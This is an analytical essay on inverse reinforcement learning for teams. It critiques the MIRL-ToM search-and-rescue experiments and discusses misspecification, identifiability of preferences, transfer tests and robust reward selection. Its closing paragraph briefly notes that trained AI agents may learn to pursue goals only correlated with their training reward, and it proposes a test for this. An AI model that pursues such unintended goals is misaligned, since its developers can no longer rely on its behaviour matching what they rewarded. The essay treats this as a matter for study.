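Many multi-agent methods assume that teammates know each other's rewards. Two strangers on a rescue don't have this knowledge, so the medic has to infer from the explorer's movements whether the explorer tends to come when called. MIRL-ToM models this inference with *theory of mind*, a term from psychology for reasoning about what others want and believe.

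The analyst first writes down a few *profiles*, which are complete reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. Each agent begins with a probability for each profile of its partner and updates it after every action the partner takes:

new probability of profile m ∝ P(a | m) × old probability of m,

where P(a | m) is the probability that a partner with profile m would take the observed action a in that situation. Suppose the medic considers three profiles equally likely, and the explorer then walks towards its call. If a partner would do that with probability 0.6 under the first profile, 0.1 under the second and 0.3 under the third, those numbers become the medic's new probabilities. If the explorer makes an equally telling move at the next step, they become 0.78, 0.02 and 0.20.

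Applying this update to the demonstrations gives the beliefs each agent might have held about its partner at every step. The program then fits each agent's weights separately by maximum entropy, using the feature-matching update. To predict an agent's feature counts, it simulates that agent alongside a partner whose actions follow the mixture of profiles the agent believes in at that step. This is the one-agent reduction, with beliefs replacing the partner's estimated policy.

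The learned weights don't have to match any profile, because the profiles only describe the partner. But the medic's beliefs have to be reconstructed, because the trajectories don't record them, and a different list of profiles would give different beliefs.

### The design

Wu and colleagues built the task in PsychSim, a simulator for agents that reason about one another. The medic has six features and the explorer has three. Two of the nine are distances on the grid. The other seven equal 1 when the agent takes a particular action in a suitable state, such as triaging a victim it has found.

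The demonstrations consist of 16 trajectories of 25 steps each. The two agents knew each other's true rewards, planned two steps ahead and chose their actions by softmax. PsychSim has a "rationality" setting that corresponds to β, but the paper doesn't give its value. The fitting method received the trajectories but no information about what the agents knew about each other.

It then fitted the same trajectories under four assumptions about what each agent believed:

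- True partner: the agent is certain that its partner has the true weights.
- Opposite partner: the agent is certain that its partner has the true weights with every sign reversed.
- Truth included: the agent starts unsure whether its partner has the true weights, the opposite weights or no goals at all, and updates as described above.
- Truth excluded: the agent starts unsure whether its partner has no goals, cares only about its tasks or cares only about social aspects, such as answering calls for help.

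Every fit started from uniform weights and ran for at most 30 updates. At each update, the program simulated 16 new trajectories to estimate the predicted counts.

### True and learned weights

The opposite-partner fits never settled, so the paper gives weights for the other three conditions only.

| Medic's weight on | True | True partner | Truth included | Truth excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
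| Distance to a found victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Call for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

| Explorer's weight on | True | True partner | Truth included | Truth excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
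| Search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The medic's true weight on an evacuation is 21 times the weight on a step of waiting, but all three fits make them about equal. In the true-partner fit, waiting has the largest weight, at 0.27 per step, compared with 0.25 for evacuation and 0.23 for triage. Ignoring the tiny weight on distance, a medic who had those weights and made no mistakes would stand beside an injured person indefinitely.

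The explorer's weights depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about its beliefs. The weight on responding to a caller is close to zero in one fit, but in another it is larger than the other two weights combined.

### How well the weights reproduce behaviour

Wu and colleagues score behaviour by the feature-count difference, summed over all features, and by policy divergence. They measure policy divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

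Even the true weights don't score zero on the first measure, because 16 new trajectories differ from the 16 demonstrations by chance, so their score is a floor for judging the others. An agent with the opposite weights provides a worst case.

| Score | True weights, rerun | True partner | Truth included | Truth excluded | Opposite weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: count difference | 2.38 | 4.52 | 7.53 | 4.50 | 30.55 |
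| Medic: policy divergence | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Explorer: count difference | 2.25 | 3.06 | 2.13 | 1.26 | 14.84 |
| Explorer: policy divergence | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The explorer's behaviour is close to the original in all three fits. In the truth-included fit, the weights rank evacuation last when it should be first, but a check of feature counts would miss this error because the count difference of 2.13 is slightly below the floor. Those weights produce 6.34 searches and 2.63 evacuations per trajectory, against 6.59 and 2.94 in the rerun with the true weights.

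The truth-excluded fit scores 1.26, well below the floor. Its weights can't be better than the true ones, so the low score is a sign of how much these scores vary by chance.

The medic's behaviour matches less closely. Its count differences are about two to three times the floor, and its policy divergence is roughly half that of a medic with opposite goals. Wu and colleagues attribute the divergence to the differences in the weights, and note that the action probabilities also depend on the weights' overall size.

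The medic's published floor of 2.38 may be too low, however. A medic with the opposite weights has a count of zero for every feature, so its difference of 30.55 from the demonstrations must be the total of the demonstrated counts. The counts in the rerun add up to 33.92, so the rerun must differ from the demonstrations by at least 3.37. Either the published floor is an average over several reruns or one of the figures is wrong. If the floor is 3.4 or more, the medic's difference of 4.5 in two of the fits looks like a fairly good match.

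### Did the fit recover relative importance?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned weights don't match the true ones exactly, but argue that they still show the relative importance of some features. In their reading, the medic's top priority is dealing with victims, which they take to include waiting for the explorer, and the explorer's priorities are searching and evacuating. They consider the behaviour scores a better test, since different rewards can produce similar behaviour.

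This is partly right for the medic. Triage and evacuation are among its three largest weights in every fit, but so is waiting, which is tied for last among the true weights. The medic also doesn't wait only for the explorer's sake. In the example trajectory that Wu and colleagues describe, it waits at step 10 because it has no known victims left to treat.

The explorer's supposed priorities match its learned weights in two of the three fits. The exception is the truth-included fit, where responding to a caller comes first by a wide margin. The supposed priorities also differ slightly from the explorer's true ones, which give a unit of the caller feature the same weight as a search.

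Wu and colleagues do not report cosine similarities. We calculated the ones below from their rounded weights and included two baselines that do not use the data.

| Cosine similarity to the true weights | Medic | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| True partner | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Truth included | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Truth excluded | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Uniform weights | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Random non-negative weights (average) | 0.51 | 0.82 |

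The medic's fits beat both baselines. But someone might guess from the task description alone that the medic cares only about evacuation, and that guess would score 0.95.

All of the explorer's fits score worse than the uniform weights they started from, so by this measure, 30 updates on the data moved the explorer's weights away from the true ones. The truth-included fit scores worse than an average random guess. The scores depend on the units of the distance feature, so their exact order is not very reliable, but they give no evidence that the method recovered the explorer's weights.

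The paper also claims that the weights in the truth-included and truth-excluded fits are very close to those in the true-partner fit. The same arithmetic supports this for the medic, with cosine similarities of 0.99 in both cases, but not for the explorer, where the similarities are 0.34 and 0.71 respectively.

Multiplying each weight by its feature count shows how the errors change each feature's apparent share of the medic's reward. If we use the counts from the rerun with the true weights and ignore discounting, evacuations supply 50% of the medic's true reward and waiting supplies 7%. Under the learned weights, evacuations supply 15% to 19% and waiting supplies 45% to 52%.

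### What the assumed partner changes

The opposite-partner fits failed because no weights could raise the predicted number of evacuations to the demonstrated number. An evacuation requires both agents. If the medic is certain that the explorer dislikes evacuations, the simulated explorer will rarely if ever join one, however much the medic wants to evacuate people. The update therefore keeps changing the weights. Wu and colleagues report that the weights either oscillated or had not converged when the updates ran out.

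An analyst would notice this failure, but the failure of the explorer's truth-included fit is harder to catch because the fit converged and matched the feature counts.

It also had the true profile on its list, which should have helped. The belief updates clearly favoured the true profile over random behaviour and gave the opposite profile a very low probability by the end of a trajectory. Yet the explorer's estimated weights were further from the truth than in the fit that excluded the true profile, where the method could not tell whether the explorer was mainly task-focused or mainly social.

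One possible reason is that the truth-included fit simulates doubts the real agents never had. At the first step, its simulated explorer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the medic has opposite goals, whereas the explorer in the demonstrations knew the medic's rewards. This mismatch could distort the weights. But each condition has only one set of learned weights, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so chance may be the better explanation.

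In a separate test, closer to the situation the method was designed for, the demonstrators themselves began unsure whether their partner had the true weights, the opposite weights or no goals, and updated their beliefs as they worked. MIRL-ToM reproduced their feature counts with total differences of 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer. The largest single error was in the explorer's searches, with 6.50 per trajectory instead of 8.25.

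According to the paper's abstract, the method recovered agents' rewards whether their teammates were known or unknown. For unknown teammates, however, the paper reports only feature counts, not the learned weights. The explorer's truth-included fit is a good reason not to infer the weights from the feature counts.

Wu and colleagues recognise that the method depends heavily on the initial profiles. They suggest adding the learned rewards to those profiles and fitting again until the weights stop changing. This might help if the first weights are roughly right. If not, the explorer would come to expect the medic's exaggerated interest in waiting. Later, *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) used meta-learning, in which a system learns from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one, to infer teammates' goals. It uses those inferences to generate plans for a team, not to estimate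 reward weights.

### Why the weights might be wrong

Misjudging the explorer's rewards can't be the main reason for the errors in the medic's weights, because those weights were no better in the true-partner fit, which used the explorer's actual rewards. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one may be right.

A victim needs triage before evacuation, and the medic averages 2.97 triages and 2.94 evacuations in the rerun. If the two counts rise and fall together across trajectories, the data mostly determine the sum of their weights. A fit that starts with equal weights would then keep them nearly equal, as all three fits did. This can't fully explain the errors, because the fits also get the sum wrong. Under the true weights, triage and evacuation together are worth about 14 searches, but in the fits they are worth only about 3 or 4.

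Equal averages also don't prove that the counts vary together, so the first step would be to compare them trajectory by trajectory. In a new simulation, some victims could be ready for evacuation from the start, and others could leave on their own after triage. How the program counts these events is also worth checking, because the demonstrations with unknown teammates contain more evacuations than triages (2.68 against 2.49), which shouldn't be possible if every victim needs triage first.

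**Waiting may get credit for evacuations.** The medic often has to wait for the explorer before an evacuation, so the fit may attribute the evacuation's reward to waiting itself. To test this, an experimenter could split the waiting feature in two, one for waiting beside a victim who is ready and one for waiting anywhere else, and give both a true weight of 0.03. If this explanation is right, only the first should get a large learned weight.

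**The fit may have stopped too early.** Wu and colleagues say that most weights settled within about 15 updates, but they reduced the step size as the fit went on. If each step was 10% smaller than the last, the first 15 updates make up 83% of the total step size over 30 updates, so the weights would appear to settle even if they had not converged. Wu and colleagues make this point about the opposite-partner fits, whose curves seem to converge only because the steps shrink. The other fits used the same schedule.

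The paper doesn't print the demonstrated counts for this test, but only one set fits all five of the explorer's reported differences: about 5.1 for the caller feature, 7.1 for searches and 2.6 for evacuations. The true-partner weights produce a caller count of only 2.4, so a feature-matching update would raise the weight on that feature, which was 0.01 when the fit ended and should have been 0.25. However, the printed weights add up to about 1, so the researchers may have rescaled them. Rescaling would change how sharply a softmax agent acts on the weights, which could also explain the mismatch.

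If the fit stopped before converging, the scale of the features would affect the learned weights. The medic waits about nine times per trajectory but evacuates only about three times, so errors in the waiting count can be larger and move the waiting weight faster. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation and refitting would test for this, because a converged fit without a penalty should give the same weights once they are converted back to the original units.

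**Sixteen trajectories may be too few.** The explorer's caller count averages about 5.1 in the demonstrations and 6.5 in the rerun, although both come from the same weights. At least one of these averages must differ noticeably from its long-run value, and a fit that matched the demonstrations perfectly would reproduce any error in them. Each update adds noise because the predicted counts also come from only 16 trajectories.

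The most useful next run would repeat the true-partner condition with several thousand demonstrations, a similar number of simulated trajectories per update and a small constant step size. The experimenter would fit the weights twice, starting once from uniform weights and once from the true ones, and continue until the predicted counts matched those in the demonstrations. If both fits ended near the true weights, the original problem was too little data or too few updates, and repeating the run with 16 demonstrations would show which. If they ended at different weights that explained the data equally well, more trajectories from this task would not help, and the next step would be to change how victims become ready or when the medic has to wait.

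## From simulated teams to real ones

In most ground-truth experiments, the same behaviour model generates the demonstrations and fits them. Success shows that the optimiser works and that the data contained enough information. It can't show that real agents follow the model, because the simulated ones do so by construction. Real teams also have no known true weights, so the analyst can't score the recovered weights directly.

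An experimenter can study the first problem by introducing *misspecification* on purpose, that is, by changing how the simulated agents behave but not the fitting program. The baseline for judging the result is the error that sampling or the optimiser causes even when the model is correct.

### A feature missing from the list

Suppose an explorer chooses each turn between joining the medic's evacuation and searching alone. The medic always turns up, so joining always succeeds. The explorer's true weights are 1 for a completed evacuation, 1 for a search and 2 for working beside the medic. The analyst knows that β is 1 and that a search is worth 1, but the analyst's model has no feature for working beside the medic.

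Joining is worth 3 to the explorer and searching is worth 1, so it joins 88% of the time. The analyst concludes that an evacuation is worth 3. After 10,000 turns the standard error is about 0.03, so more data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong number. The feature counts match, and so do held-out turns from the same task. The mistake shows only when evacuations and company come apart:

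| Setting | Explorer's actual evacuation rate | Rate the fitted weights predict |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Explorer evacuates alone or searches alone | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Explorer evacuates alone or searches with the medic | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With a weaker correlation, the evacuation weight absorbs less of the missing feature's effect. If the medic worked beside the explorer in 75% of turns and helped from another room in the rest, and the explorer knew which to expect, the fitted weight would be 2.3. The explorer would then join 88% of the time in one case and 50% in the other, which would be a sign of the missing feature. If the record includes the agents' locations, an analyst can look for such differences between situations with identical listed features. An experimenter can simulate the problem by giving the agents an extra feature, hiding it from the fit and varying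 its correlation with the listed ones.

A rule the team must obey can have the same effect as a missing feature. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies players with linear dynamics and quadratic costs who share constraints, such as cars that must keep their distance. At equilibrium, each binding constraint acts like an extra linear cost. An analyst who ignores the constraint might mistake a sharp turn around another car for a sign of where the driver wanted to go.

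Their algorithm uses the known constraints to work out the extra cost and subtract it. In 100 random three-player games, the recovered costs closely reproduced the players' policies and paths. However, the equations can have several solutions, and the reported scores compare behaviour, not costs.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

An explorer who plans only a few steps ahead can seem not to value distant rewards. Suppose an explorer has time either for a nearby search, worth 1, or for an evacuation three steps away, worth 3. With γ = 0.9, the evacuation is worth 2.19 now, but an explorer who plans only two steps ahead doesn't foresee it and always searches. An analyst who assumes that the explorer plans the whole task without mistakes will conclude that an evacuation is worth at most 1.37 searches. Analysts can test for this error by generating data with one horizon, fitting it with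 several, and checking whether the likelihood is highest at the true horizon.

Other mismatches show up even in the one-turn evacuation task. In every row of the table below, the explorer's true weights are 3 for a completed evacuation and 1 for a search. The analyst knows the search weight and how often the medic evacuates (80% of rounds, except in the last row), and assumes softmax play with β = 1.

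| What the simulated explorer does | Fitted evacuation weight | What would reveal the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 3.0 | – |
| Makes more mistakes (β = 0.5) | 2.1 | Choices between one search and two |
| Believes the medic evacuates half the time | 1.9 | Asking the explorer to forecast the medic's choices |
| Expects 20% in the first half of the rounds, then learns the truth | 1.8 | Separate fits to the two halves, which give 0.75 and 3 |
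| Hears over the radio what the medic will do | 2.7 | Both evacuate in 70% of rounds, against 61% if they chose independently |
| Expects a partner who flips a coin, as the medic also does | 2.4 | Evacuation rates that rise from 62% as the pair gains experience |

The explorer in the last row is not at equilibrium, since neither agent's expectations match what the other does. Every mismatch here lowers the estimate, but others could raise it. For example, an explorer who overestimated the medic would seem to value evacuations at more than 3.

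All of these fits would converge, unlike the opposite-partner fits in the search-and-rescue experiment, so a failure to converge would not reveal the mismatch. An experimenter should therefore introduce each mismatch separately and increase its strength until the weights become too inaccurate for their purpose. Some mismatches can also be corrected directly. For example, if the agents use a radio, the analyst can record the messages and include them in the state.

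### How much mismatch a fit tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat this question mathematically for a single agent. The sequel gives an exact condition for softmax models. The error stays small if, for any true reward, the agent behaves like a softmax agent with a nearby reward. Two rewards are nearby if the STARC distance between them, which ignores shaping and scale, is small.

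This test cannot detect an error of any size in β, because a wrong β changes only the scale of the reward. The wrong β caused an error in the table because the analyst had fixed the weight of a search at 1, so rescaling altered the ratio.

A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. If the reward can be any function, even a tiny mistake in γ removes any guarantee that the halved STARC distance will be below 0.5. For example, with the progress feature from earlier, an analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell a weight of 0 on progress from a weight of 100. If the rescuer's real γ is slightly different, progress affects its choices, and a weight of 100 could outweigh everything else.

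The same result holds for errors in the transition rule. This matters for teams because the one-agent reduction averages transitions over the partners' actions. Whenever those actions affect the next state, an error in a partner's estimated policy also causes an error in the transition rule.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful in the worst case. When β = 1 and the alternative to searching is worth nothing, an agent with a weight of 0.01 on searching chooses it 50.25% of the time, and an agent with a weight of −0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. These agents have opposite preferences, but an error of half a percentage point in either observed policy would make it look like the other.

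These theorems rule out guarantees that cover every possible reward, but they don't show that a typical fit goes badly wrong. The sequel suggests that restricting the rewards might help, and linear features can restrict them. Suppose an explorer with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between a search now, worth 1, and an evacuation two steps later, worth 3. An analyst who knows the value of a search but assumes γ = 0.89 will estimate 3.07 for the evacuation, and one who assumes 0.8 will estimate 3.80. The error grows gradually because no combination of these features is a shaping term. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, so the problem of missing features remains.

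Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model more realistic reduces them.

### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both the weights and the behaviour model. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into policies and includes all the agent's biases. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

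The softmax formula gives a less artificial example. An explorer with weights of 3 and 1 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with weights of −3 and −1 and β = −1. The second explorer hates evacuations but usually chooses badly by its own weights, so it acts like the first, which wants evacuations and usually chooses well. Observing them with new partners or in new buildings can't tell them apart, because they behave the same in every environment. An analyst who sets β to 1 excludes the second explorer by assumption.

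Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the two explorers are about equally simple. A planner that ignores rewards is also among the simplest options, since it needs little more than a description of the policy.

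They go further and conjecture that any *reasonable* account of a person's motives and biases would be more complex than these degenerate ones. Their argument for this is weaker. They say such an account would contain a great deal of information, but it might still be the shortest way to produce the person's behaviour. The argument from reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope the task can be done by finding a small set of *normative assumptions* and inferring the rest from data. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

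If the analyst assumes that the explorer would rather rescue someone than leave them behind, they can rule out the explorer with reversed signs. They can then calibrate β using a choice with known stakes. For example, if a search is worth 1, an explorer choosing between one search and two picks two 73% of the time at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.5. Learning a whole planner is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

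### Transfer tests

Without true weights, an analyst can still test predictions by changing the partner or the dynamics, writing down what the fitted weights predict, and then observing the team. This is a stronger test than predicting more behaviour in the original setting. The explorer who liked company passed every check in the original task, but one session of solo evacuations would have exposed the error. Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen experiment used the same idea in simulation, by replacing one chef and measuring how the other fared.

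Ren and Kamgarpour examine how far learned costs can transfer in games without constraints. They assume that the learned costs and the new dynamics each contain errors of at most ε. They prove that each player's true cost differs between the equilibrium under the learned costs and the equilibrium under the true costs by at most a constant multiple of ε.

The constant in this bound is very large because it includes the product of the number of players and a factor greater than 1, raised to a power proportional to the square of the number of time steps. For three players and 20 steps, this term exceeds 10^190 even if the exponent is exactly 20², or 400. The theorem therefore describes how errors grow but gives no usable margin of safety.

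The experiments are more informative about size. In a simulation of three cars at a crossing, the median change in cost grew linearly until ε reached 0.075 and faster after that. At ε = 0.1, the cars no longer followed their original paths. Ren and Kamgarpour then learned costs for three small wheeled robots from an equilibrium computed for the lab floor. They estimated how the wheels behaved on other surfaces, then recomputed the equilibrium and ran the robots ten times for each surface.

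| Surface | Change in dynamics (ε) | Average change in cost | Increase over the lab floor, per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab floor | 0 | 0.77 | – |
| Paper | 0.195 | 2.46 | 8.7 |
| Fabric | 0.618 | 6.13 | 8.7 |
| Wet floor | 2.81 | 42.25 | 14.8 |

The last column is the same for paper and fabric, so the growth is close to linear over that range. On the wet floor the wheels slipped and the robots didn't move. The robots were real, but the demonstrations came from an equilibrium that the researchers had computed from chosen costs. The experiment therefore tests a change in dynamics, but not whether people or independently trained agents would follow the behaviour model.

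Success under a small change in the dynamics is also weak evidence that the costs are correct. The proof requires only that the learned costs, apart from their small error, produce the same policies as the true costs in the original setting. Since both sets of policies change little when the dynamics change little, they stay close even if the costs are very different. By the same argument, a robot that kept its old control rule would do nearly as well.

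A useful transfer test therefore needs a change large enough that the remaining candidate weights predict different behaviour, and a baseline policy copied from the old setting. For teams, the analyst can fit the weights using some partners and predict how the agents will behave with others after they have had time to learn what the new partners do.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Often several rewards pass every available test, and the analyst still has to make a prediction or deploy a policy. Most methods use whichever reward the program returned. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over all feasible rewards.

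In their example, Alice values three kinds of item on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, where the true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02 under the feasible rewards. The method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

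The range is more informative than the midpoint because it includes zero, which means the evidence doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers. An analyst can report the rubble example in the same way. If the weight on joint success is between 0 and 4, the original data are consistent with agent 1 helping 27% to 73% of the time when its partner never helps. A prediction of 50% would then be off by at most 23 percentage points.

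A whole policy chosen for the worst case is generally hard to compute and can be overly cautious. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set, and prove that this is the same as planning with the average reward.

The average depends on how one bounds the set. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values of states and actions in a way that gives every policy equal weight. For an agent that makes no mistakes, the average reward is then 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a softmax agent, it is log π, up to scale and a constant, which is the reward that the free choice v = 0 produced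 earlier.

Both formulas reward repeating the demonstrated actions. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every move in a test on a 10 × 10 grid, the resulting policy still favored repeating the original actions. That would be wrong for an explorer who had pressed "right" to reach a victim and now needs to press "left". Without features, we can't tell from the data whether the explorer cared about the button or the victim. The average is a reasonable compromise for deployment, but it shouldn't be reported as what the agent values.

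### Evidence that can stand in for known weights

With human teams, an experimenter can control part of the reward by paying for outcomes. Participants may also care about things that nobody pays for, so their full weights can't be read off the payments, but a *change* in payment should change the fitted weights by a known amount. If the experimenter raises the payment for an evacuation by 1 and the model is right, the fitted evacuation weight rises by 1. It would rise by only about 0.6 for the explorer who believed the medic came half the time, and by 0.5 for the one whose β was 0.5.

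This intervention wouldn't reveal that the model lacks a feature for company. That explorer's fitted weight on an evacuation would go from 3 to 4, as the analyst expected, although its actual weight had gone from 1 to 2. To find the missing feature, the experimenter has to vary who works beside whom.

The analyst can also use stated preferences, for example by asking the explorer whether it would rather evacuate someone alone or search with the medic. Each comparison between two trajectories adds an inequality that the weights must satisfy, so Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case method can combine such answers with demonstrations. People's reports have their own errors, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. Agreement between reports and fitted weights is still useful evidence, because a wrong partner model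 and a badly ordered questionnaire are unlikely to cause the same mistake.

The developers of an AI team may have a record of the reward they used in training. An analyst can fit weights to the trained agents' behaviour without using that record, then compare the weights with it. This is closer to a real application than simulating softmax agents, because nobody has made the agents follow the fitting model. But the recorded reward may not be the one that best describes the agents. Training may have stopped early, the developers may have added temporary rewards, or the agents may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training.

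If the fitted and recorded weights disagree, the analyst can place the agents in a setting where the two predict different behaviour. If the recorded weights predict the behaviour better, the fit is probably wrong. If the fitted weights predict it better, the agents may have learned something other than what their developers rewarded.
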